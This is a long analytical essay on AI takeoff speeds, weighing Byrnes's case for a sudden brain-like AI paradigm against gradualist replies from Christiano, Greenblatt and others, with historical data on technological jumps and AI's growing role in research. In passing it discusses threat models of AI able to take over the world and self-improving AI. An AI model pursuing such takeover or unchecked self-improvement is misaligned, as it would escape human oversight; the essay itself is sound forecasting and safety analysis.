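Pathway, another AI company, describes its Dragon Hatchling family of models as "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". Their brain-inspired features include sparse activity, local interactions and a memory that keeps changing during use. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with 150 million parameters on ARC-AGI-1. Unlike HRM, this version learns a new puzzle's rule by reading the examples into its memory, without retraining or an identification number for the puzzle. It then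 works on the answer in repeated internal steps.

Pathway's model solved 29.5 per cent of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.0007 each, which Pathway calculated from chip time. GPT 5.6 Luna, a general language model from OpenAI, solved 34.2 per cent on its low setting and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut, but that figure is based on the price OpenAI charges customers. Pathway's figure also excludes training, and Pathway trained its model specifically on puzzles of this kind. Auditors reproduced the score, but they were co-authors and had no access to the model's parameters. Pathway is keeping the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't yet test which parts of the design are responsible for the score.

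In further tests, the model saw examples of two to four coloured bars being put in order. It could then sort five bars almost perfectly, but with eight it got 1 answer in 24 right. In a similar test, adding an example with eight bars raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model had therefore learned something about sorting, but not a general procedure.

### Whether resemblance to the brain produces the efficiency

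Beren Millidge, the neuroscientist who thinks machine learning researchers have already explained much of how the cortex works, showed with two colleagues in 2020 that under certain conditions predictive coding closely approximates backpropagation in almost any network. The brain may therefore use local updates to do roughly what deep learning already does directly. Networks trained to recognise images also develop internal responses that help predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. On this view, the cortex is a large general-purpose network that learns mainly by prediction. The remaining differences would be in its scale, its data and the signals that direct its learning, and researchers shouldn't expect to find a learning rule that needs much less compute.

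The opposing argument is that similar results don't require similar algorithms. Two systems that look at the same world may both learn to detect edges and faces, even if one needs far more examples than the other. If the brain approximates backpropagation, that would explain only how it adjusts its connections, not how people keep learning throughout life without forgetting most of what they knew. Byrnes can also treat HRM and Monty as wrong or partial guesses about the cortex. If the brain's method, like the copied steam engine, works only when all its parts are in place, testing one part at a time will miss it.

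That defence is reasonable, but then these experiments can't count in favour of brain-like AI either. Where researchers have isolated the brain-like parts, the gains have been modest or have come from something else. Repeated refinement improved HRM, but computer programs have always used loops, and the refinement worked best with more ordinary backpropagation. A plain transformer can also solve some of these puzzles cheaply. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes one with four layers and no recursion that was trained in two hours for about $2, including the cost of the test, and scored 27.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The brain itself is still the best evidence that a brain-like method could reach general intelligence with little computation.

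## The reply that weaker versions would come first

Even if a brain-like method with that kind of efficiency exists, it could arrive gradually, because inventors rarely build the best version of anything first. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will work out how to make a slightly worse general AI before anybody makes a very good one, and that the worse one would already transform the world. He published this in February 2018, before the first GPT model existed, so his argument does not depend on language models reaching general intelligence.

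The argument for a gradual takeoff requires both that worse versions come first and that they are useful enough for people to pay for them. Nearly everyone accepts the first claim. The second is needed because a prototype that does nothing of value would not change anything or warn anyone.

Christiano expects useful early versions mostly for economic reasons. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and collected the profits. He also expects designers to give up speed and low cost to get general ability as early as they can. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, so even the four-year doubling that Christiano expects to come first would be a dramatic change.

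### Precursors that did almost nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long predicted a sudden takeoff, disputed the second part of the argument in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He agreed that every invention has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology has even 10 per cent of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

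Yudkowsky's most useful example is the nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. With a factor of 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its original level after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny improvement in the design therefore makes a very large difference to the output. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could behave similarly.

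Christiano answered that human researchers already keep AI progress going, whereas the chain reaction in a reactor below the threshold dies down. Suppose humans contribute one unit of progress a year and AI contributes an eighth of a unit, doubling every year. Total annual progress rises from 1.125 units to 1.25, 1.5, 2 and then 3. Progress speeds up a great deal, but over several years. In 2021 Christiano guessed that once AI was about as productive as human researchers, it would take about a year to become twice as impactful.

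They also disagreed about chimpanzees, which have brains about a third the size of ours but no science. Christiano thinks the jump from chimpanzees to humans happened because evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, while engineers will select AI for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain still produced a huge range of new abilities, so small changes with large effects must be possible. That inference is fair, but a single case doesn't show how often engineers would come across such changes.

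Christiano allowed that progress can jump in a field where few people have spent much money, and he thinks this partly explains the sudden improvement in computer Go when DeepMind took an interest. He did not expect this of AI as a whole, because the industry would have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI became dangerous. Byrnes's method would start in a neglected field, but to matter it would have to beat language models at work on which companies already spend enormous sums.

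Christiano's prediction that coding assistants would improve step by step has held up well for language models. Byrnes can accept this, since he thinks the history of language models is weak evidence about a method that learns differently. Their disagreement is therefore about the new method.

### Greenblatt's objections to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt made the gradualist case in reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He doesn't feel strongly that language models will lead to superintelligence, and says his view doesn't depend on it. He expects a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of one lasting about a decade. Byrnes expects two years at most, so their ranges overlap. They differ more about what the world would look like before takeoff and how much hardware the first important system would use.

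Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, researchers will use the method on a very large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Byrnes accepts that early versions will work worse, but replies that they won't do anything impressive that existing AI can't do until the project is within 30 person-years of superintelligence.

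This depends on whether extra computation can make up for missing ideas. Byrnes thinks this is the most likely reason his hardware estimate might be far too low, so he can't easily dismiss it. An outsider with a promising but inefficient method could probably afford to try it at scale, as long as it had some result to show investors. At $2 per chip-hour, and with each H100 performing about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Flapping Airplanes has raised $1 billion.

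Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version with language models, so that its first successes would look like further progress on the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that the parts would be worth combining. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the important part, and that AI companies already know about the brain's other useful tricks, such as learning from errors in predicted reward. Researchers do combine methods when they can. V-JEPA 2, for example, answered questions about videos only after its makers attached a language model. This shows that people would try the combination, but nobody knows how well an incomplete cortical algorithm would work inside a language model.

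Imitation could also make progress more gradual. Greenblatt argues that developers can add it to almost any learning method, and that a human brain would probably perform better if modified to absorb 10^26 operations' worth of the best human data. Byrnes imagines a woman, Alice, with a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she heard Bob say in the same situation. He thinks the module would hinder her understanding. In his view, it is useful to predict what Bob would say, but not to say it automatically.

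Greenblatt has the stronger argument. Developers wouldn't have to force the system to repeat its data, and if human data helps the system become useful sooner, it matters little whether the process is called prediction or imitation. LeWAM already shows that a world model can start from imitated actions and improve on them by planning. Byrnes also argues that a system relying on imitation would probably be no better than a language model. His forecast starts only when the new method does something language models can't, so years of commercially useful progress could come first without contradicting it.

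Byrnes's belief that intelligence has a simple core supports his case less than it first appears to. Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is much more complicated than a language model, which Byrnes disputes. Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, a simple algorithm can take a long time to find. Byrnes agrees and expects most of that time to pass while the method still looks irrelevant, but the algorithm's simplicity doesn't show that he is right about the timing.

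Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what happens after the first success. Byrnes gives the example of an AI learning to run a restaurant. He thinks supporters of language models imagine a research project that collects emails from successful restaurants or builds a restaurant simulator, whereas a brain-like AI would learn the job as a person does. Greenblatt thinks the difference matters little if AIs can do such projects quickly and cheaply. Byrnes answers that they often can't, because the data may be expensive or not exist. If he is right, a brain-like AI would spread through the economy faster, but how long it would take to build is a separate question.

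### The climb from a thousand times worse than the brain

Byrnes challenged gradualists to name something that could hold a new method back for years after its first impressive results. Greenblatt's answer is inefficiency. An early system might already beat top experts at some tasks but need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match them overall. Closing that gap would take three years if researchers made the method ten times more efficient each year, or just over six if they made it three times more efficient each year.

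During that time, the supply of chips would limit what the system could do. On Carlsmith's preferred estimate of the brain's speed, a thousand human childhoods of computation come to 6 × 10^26 operations, six times the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. On Byrnes's own estimate, they come to only 6 × 10^23, which an outsider could afford. The first version of a system a thousand times less efficient than the brain could therefore need a giant data centre or only a modest rented cluster, depending on the estimate.

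Byrnes thinks the gap would close quickly, because researchers who understood the brain in outline could look up the remaining details in the neuroscience literature. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research. Greenblatt's view is the more ordinary one, since engineers usually need years to make a new machine efficient. It also answers Byrnes's challenge, because inefficiency could keep a system below superhuman level without stopping it from doing valuable work.

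Evolution works in small steps, which is another reason to expect gradual progress. Each of the brain's innovations should have been useful when it appeared, unless the brain's algorithm is so simple that evolution found it almost in one step. A commenter who made this argument said its main weakness is that one innovation might account for most of the value, even if each earlier step helped a little.

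The commenter who compared the brain to a copied steam engine also suggested that rats may already have all the basic insights. Getting from a rat to a human would have taken evolution a long time partly because a larger brain needs more blood vessels and better protection from cancer. A programmer could enlarge the network by changing one number.

Byrnes replies that being useful to an animal is a much lower bar than doing intellectual work that language models can't do. A fish's brain is useful to the fish, but an AI as intelligent as a fish would not compete with Claude. Because the algorithm evolved, partial versions of it probably do something useful, but that doesn't show that companies would pay for them.

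### AlphaGo Zero's passage through the human range

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and its training record helps to test Byrnes's comparison. Go programs and players have Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

Greenblatt reads DeepMind's graph as showing that one version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 2,400 after 15 hours of training, roughly the level of the world's 1,000th best player. After 40 hours it had reached 4,000, somewhat better than the best human. It therefore crossed the top of the human range with less than three times as much computation. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that a larger version trained for 40 days and reached 5,185.

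Greenblatt converts this into standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how far someone is from the average. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, someone 2 SDs above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone at 4 SDs ranks about 63rd, and someone at 5 SDs would be slightly better than the best. If between 100,000 and a million people play Go seriously, AlphaGo Zero improved by about 1.9 SDs in its 25-hour climb, or about 4 SDs for every tenfold increase in computation.

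He thinks this overstates the speed. Programs often improve quickly late in a training run because of how designers schedule the learning, and the larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings. He estimates a gain of 2–4 SDs per tenfold increase in computation. By his estimate, going from a skilled player at 2 SDs to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

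Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute for AI that matches top human professionals, and says this estimate has "huge error bars". Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* bases it partly on GPT-4, which scored between 0.5 and 1.4 SDs higher than GPT-3.5 on several admissions tests, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. It also cites OpenAI's o3, which scored about 1 SD higher than o1 in programming contests, with ten times the compute. The 1.2 SD estimate assumes that developers use part of each gain to run three times as many copies, each 25 per cent faster.

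The table shows how much this slope matters for the same climb of 5.5 SDs. The third column assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, Greenblatt's estimate of the usual rate. The last column assumes that it grows a millionfold in a year, his median guess for the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

| SDs gained per tenfold compute | Extra compute needed | Time at the usual rate | Time with automated research |
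|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 1.2 years | 3 months |
| 2 | 560 times | 2.3 years | 5 to 6 months |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 3.9 years | 9 months |

At the usual rate, only the steepest slope gives a takeoff within Byrnes's two years. But if large data centres already existed, the owner of a new method wouldn't have to wait for effective compute to grow. A training run of 10^26 operations uses 160,000 times as much computation as Byrnes estimates for a human childhood. If a method needed only a childhood's worth of computation to reach skilled-human level, existing hardware would be enough for the whole climb even at 1.2 SDs, whereas a method that needed 10^26 operations to reach that level would leave its owners no such reserve. The amount of computation the first useful version needs matters more than the slope.

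Other board-game programs passed through the human range much more slowly. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go programs had also improved for years before AlphaGo. DeepMind (2017) gives Crazy Stone, an earlier program, a rating of about 1,900, compared with 3,144 for the first AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games.

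Byrnes answers that language models correspond to the earlier Go programs, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt accepts the comparison for the sake of argument but says it supports his own view. On this analogy, language models would first do a substantial part of human work, and a new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That would be a fast takeoff, but DeepMind was a well-funded laboratory owned by Google, not an obscure group with a gaming graphics card.

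### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano says history strongly favours gradual progress, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) offers a way to check this. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 five years later would represent 100 years of progress in 5, or a jump of 95 years.

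They examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology.

| Largest jump found | Number of trends | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 | 32% |

These shares are higher than you would expect for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They call their figures a loose upper bound. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 per cent. Its author suggests that perhaps a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, which would be 8 per cent of the technologies surveyed.

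Such jumps are also rare at any given moment. The average trend had a clear hundred-year jump about once in a thousand years, and only 1.4 per cent of new data points produced one. However, an AI jump worth just five years of progress at today's rate would be a major event, and the survey didn't count jumps that small. The best chess programs had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won its contest in 2012.

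Ten events caused all the clear hundred-year jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each one and suggests possible causes.

| Event | What improved | Size of jump in years | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
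| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Cable replaced ships again after the first one failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from far away |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
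| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics, a critical mass and huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | A missile must fly very fast to go that far |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Unexpected class of materials |

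Several of these were jumps in a single feature that did little for overall usefulness. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Across the survey, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a hundred-year jump.

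This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve. AI companies work on general usefulness, which is more like a product's main function than like the height of a pyramid. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, though, and Grace lists the effect of deliberate effort as a question that still needs study.

Transatlantic flight is the best historical model for Byrnes's scenario. In 1903 the Wright brothers' Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't get across. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they crossed about four times as fast as the best ship. A learning method's progress could be hidden in the same way if it had to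 master language, for example, before it could compete with existing AI at all.

Grace adds that someone watching the right trend could have predicted the jump in missile speeds, because rockets were improving faster than planes. Doing the same for a new kind of AI would mean tracking its progress on small tasks for years while language models were still better at everything useful. That is harder than tracking rockets, because nobody knows which small tasks to watch or how good a method has to be at them before it can do intellectual work.

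## The reply that language models will get there first or find the new method

A new method could improve unnoticed for years and still arrive too late to matter, because language models might reach general intelligence and transform the world before any rival matures. Whether or not that happens, language models might discover the new method themselves, and it would then be one more step in a process already under way at the frontier labs.

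A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* combines the two possibilities into a dilemma for Byrnes. Language models presumably have to surpass human researchers before they can invent a better paradigm. If they never do, there is little reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's core algorithm for decades without finding it. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that models too limited to do research alone still help people find the method sooner.

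### Nine years and sixteen years

Scott Alexander thinks a new paradigm could come sooner. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence needs one. He estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. AI has gone nine years without an advance as large as the transformer and sixteen without one as large as modern deep learning, so he expects to wait about nine more years for the first and sixteen for the second. He gives the first a 25 per cent chance of coming within about three years, and the second the same chance within about five.

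He doesn't derive the 25 per cent, but a simple model gives the same result. Suppose someone looks in on a wait at a random moment. There is a one-in-four chance that at least three quarters of the wait is over, and then the time left is at most a third of the time already gone. More generally, if t years have gone by:

chance that the wait ends within x years = x ÷ (t + x)

For the transformer, t is 9, and the chance of an equal advance within three years is 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. The table applies the formula to four of the milestones Alexander lists.

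| Last advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

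The answer depends heavily on how large the missing advance is, and people disagree about that. Byrnes expects a learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet, so the deep-learning row or the one below it may suit his view better than the transformer row. The model also assumes that the question is asked at a random moment, but people tend to ask about the next paradigm during a boom. An advance as large as the transformer might still not supply what language models lack.

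Another weakness is that the rule counts years and ignores how much research people do in them. Alexander thinks the rule overstates the wait, because new researchers usually make up for the easy discoveries running out and the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. If research effort doubled every three years, for example, and the rule applied to effort instead of time, the three years in the transformer row would shrink to about 13 months. If good ideas became harder to find faster than effort grew, the wait would lengthen.

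Alexander also expects a shorter delay between discovery and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to build up the computing power, which they now have. This makes an early new paradigm more plausible, but the 25 per cent figure is the chance of a new paradigm, not of a sudden takeoff. A takeoff would also depend on who finds the method and how fast it improves, which the rule can't predict.

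### Why Byrnes thinks imitation has a ceiling

Byrnes doesn't believe language models will ever reach superintelligence, even with images and video, more reinforcement learning or better supporting software. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year without human help. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that if people were like current AI, they could do parts of this job but would need angels to step in repeatedly to keep the project on track. He expects language models to help researchers find the new paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do.

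His main reason is that imitation gives a model only what people already know. Reinforcement learning could take a model further, but Byrnes thinks it adds little. In pretraining, every token shows the network which of many possible tokens was right, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may work for several minutes and then learn only whether it succeeded. In early 2026 he cited research which found that the answer a model gives on its first attempt after reinforcement learning is usually among the answers it gives in a thousand attempts beforehand. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, while he credits pretraining with hundreds or thousands of bits.

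Ten bits can still make a great difference. Suppose a project requires solving twenty such problems in a row, with no way to check the answers in between. A model that solves each problem once in a thousand attempts would need about 10^60 attempts to finish the project, while a model that solves each problem reliably would need only one. Byrnes also conceded that the labs might have better methods than the ones outside researchers can study.

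### Imitating someone who learns

Byrnes's second argument is about continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack it because their developers stop changing the parameters when training ends, so what a user explains in one conversation doesn't carry over to another.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. When a student works through a difficult textbook, the connections in her brain change, and after a few weeks she understands a sentence that once meant nothing to her. A model with fixed parameters would have to produce the same behaviour without any such changes.

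Byrnes illustrates this with an experiment that nobody has run. Researchers would train a language model on data with all linear algebra removed. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can draw on while it works, and ask it to answer hard questions and develop the subject further. He predicts that it would fail. The concepts build on one another, so a reader has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. The network processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which he thinks is too few steps to build up all these concepts from nothing.

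One commenter replied that the model could write notes as it worked. Once it understood an idea, it could explain it in words, which would give it a better starting point for the next token. Reinforcement learning could reward notes that helped. Byrnes answered that notes are only more text, which the model would read with the same parameters that could not make sense of the textbook. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test but thought larger ones might pass.

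The commenter's other reply is a stronger objection to Byrnes's position. AI researchers already have well-developed concepts from statistics, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and these are in the training data. A model could therefore do a lot of AI research without inventing anything as new to it as linear algebra would be to a model trained without it. A language model might find the missing learning algorithm if it is a clever combination of known ideas, but Byrnes's argument still applies if the algorithm requires a new set of concepts.

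Developers can also change the parameters. A million copies of a model could each work for a week, and the company could train the next version on what they learned. Byrnes expects mistakes to build up, because the model would train on its own errors, become more confident in them and make worse ones. That danger is smaller for programs and proofs, which a computer can check, than for business decisions, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Another commenter points to Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026. It uses a second network to turn a document directly into small changes to a language model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He believes no such addition will work, but his article defends only the narrower claim that imitation isn't enough.

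### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's comparison to a search engine. To make this estimate, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records, messages and documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the results from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

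A large share of the work doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in speed. If the percentages measured working time, Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly, and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would do the same research about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since researchers still have to wait for training runs. The tasks also came from a company that builds language models, so they show how well Claude helps improve the current paradigm but give little evidence about whether it could find another.

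AI agents have also proposed and tested new network designs, within narrow limits. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu, Nan and colleagues describe a system of language-model agents that ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs which they considered state of the art. All were versions of linear attention, a design that people had already found promising. It needs less computation than the operation it replaces, which lets a transformer relate one word to another. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes an older program that started with little more than basic mathematical operations. It made random changes to algorithms built from these operations and selected the better ones. The program rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, so, like the agents, it did not discover a new paradigm.

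### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

Byrnes's example of a hard problem that might have a short answer is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that controls how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

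The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge called his attempt at a readable version, which passed 250,000 pages, an "unreadable travesty of slop".

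The proof spoils Byrnes's example because money did help to solve the problem, although AI companies had spent most of it on general-purpose models rather than number theory. A short proof may still exist, but the one found is enormous. His wider point still holds because he has other examples. In one, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework.

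The proof also counts against the simplest version of the imitation ceiling, since no human text contained it. Byrnes could still argue that the proof introduces no new concepts. Before the announcement, he said that experts with the right background could understand AI's mathematical results immediately, whereas the best human work forces even experts to learn new ways of thinking. Nobody can tell whether this proof does the same until someone extracts a readable argument from the Lean code.

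Alpöge guided Claude's search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, stresses the months of expert guidance and concludes that current AI could not have done it without a person. His conclusion is reasonable, but a tool that contributes a crucial step to such a proof is much more than a search engine.

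In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that independent Lean experts confirmed the proof. He quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind it should work for anything that people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". His argument is strong for improvements to language models, because researchers can use a small training run to test within hours whether a change saves computation.

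The reply is weaker for the kind of method Byrnes has in mind. Alpöge and Claude knew exactly what they wanted to prove, and Lean could check each intermediate result. By Byrnes's account, a brain-like algorithm would perform badly until it was nearly complete, so an agent rewarded for test scores would probably abandon it, as investors would. If each partial version scored a little better than the last, agents could find the method one improvement at a time, but then its progress would probably not be sudden.

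Finding the new method might also require someone to choose an unfashionable question and stick with it. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who argued that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, and he has a point, since hardly any people have posed such a question either. But the proof doesn't show that AI can choose a research direction, because Riemann had posed the question 167 years earlier.

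Even if a language model finds the new method, it could do so outside a frontier lab. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists, among the mathematical results of November 2026, work by a 16-year-old who ran her own AI pipeline from a laptop. Outsiders can rent models they could never afford to train. AI research assistants could therefore make a discovery by a small group more likely, unless the labs keep much better models for themselves.

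### Observations that would decide each claim

Language models will have got there first if one passes Byrnes's company test before another kind of AI overtakes them. Building such a company could take years, but a lab could test his reasoning much sooner with the linear algebra experiment. If the model mastered the missing subject from textbooks and then did original research in it, his main argument about fixed parameters would be wrong. If it failed, developers could repeat the test with a model that updated its parameters as it read.

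To judge whether language models found the first method that clearly beat them, historians would need the research records. They could credit the models only if AI agents had chosen the idea and kept working on it through poor early results, with people supplying little more than the goal. If a person had the idea and used Claude to write the code, Byrnes would have been right to call language models research tools. The records would also show whether the work was done at a frontier lab or by a small group that rented its models.

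## How deep learning overtook symbolic AI and kernel methods

A small group has changed the direction of AI before. In 2012 a professor and two graduate students at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest with neural networks trained on gaming graphics cards. A chart in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows that almost every entrant used deep learning a year later. This shift is the main precedent for one AI paradigm displacing another, though it only partly resembles a sudden advance from outside the leading labs.

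### The methods that came before

In symbolic AI, people write knowledge as facts and rules, and the program reasons by applying the rules or searching through possible steps. A medical program might contain the rule that a fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis, and a chess program searches through possible moves. Such a program needs no training data, and a person can check each step of its reasoning. Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that most mainstream research took this approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. But nobody could write rules that reliably recognised a dog from the pixels of a photograph.

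*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes neural networks as the brain-inspired alternative to symbolic AI. Neural networks did not replace symbolic AI directly. By the 2000s many researchers preferred kernel methods. The best known is the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of examples with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two examples. It lets the SVM find this boundary as if each example had many extra features, without computing those features.

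For example, suppose one class contains the numbers −1 and 1 and the other contains −3 and 3. No single cut on the number line separates them. If each number x also has the feature x², that feature equals 1 for the first class and 9 for the second, so the boundary x² = 5 separates them with the widest possible gap. The SVM can find that boundary using only the kernel k(x, y) = xy + x²y².

Researchers had good reasons to prefer SVMs to neural networks. Training an SVM is a convex problem, meaning the loss is shaped like a bowl and the program can always find the lowest point. SVMs also had a well-developed theory of when they would work on new examples, and they did well on the small datasets of the time. Neural networks were slow to train and had many settings that researchers chose by trial and error. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall a common fear that training would get stuck at a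 poor solution that no small change could improve. This turned out to be rare in large networks.

A less obvious weakness of SVMs was that they relied on experts to design useful features by hand, because a general-purpose kernel can't separate the similarities that matter from those that don't. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a Samoyed, a white dog, which can look more like a white wolf in the same pose, pixel by pixel, than like another Samoyed in a different pose. A deep network could learn useful features from the data, given enough examples.

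### From backpropagation to AlexNet

A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known, although other researchers had found the method earlier. Yann LeCun then used it to train convolutional networks. These apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so a network that learns to recognise a pen stroke in one corner can recognise it anywhere. Later layers combine strokes into larger shapes. By the late 1990s, according to LeCun and colleagues, a system built on such a network was reading more than 10 per cent of cheques in the United States.

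These networks failed on larger and more complex images, and most researchers lost interest. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton AI course that gave a student the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

One problem was that corrections faded as they passed back through the network. The units commonly used at the time multiplied each correction by at most a quarter, leaving aside the effect of the connection strengths. After eight layers, a correction could shrink to 1/65,000 of its original size, so the early layers hardly learned.

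In 2006 a group including Hinton revived interest in deep neural networks with layer-wise pretraining. The first layer learns to reconstruct its input without any labels, the second learns to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network using labelled examples. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury later reported in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that, with plenty of labelled data, pretraining mainly gave the connections starting strengths of about the right size, which simpler methods could also do.

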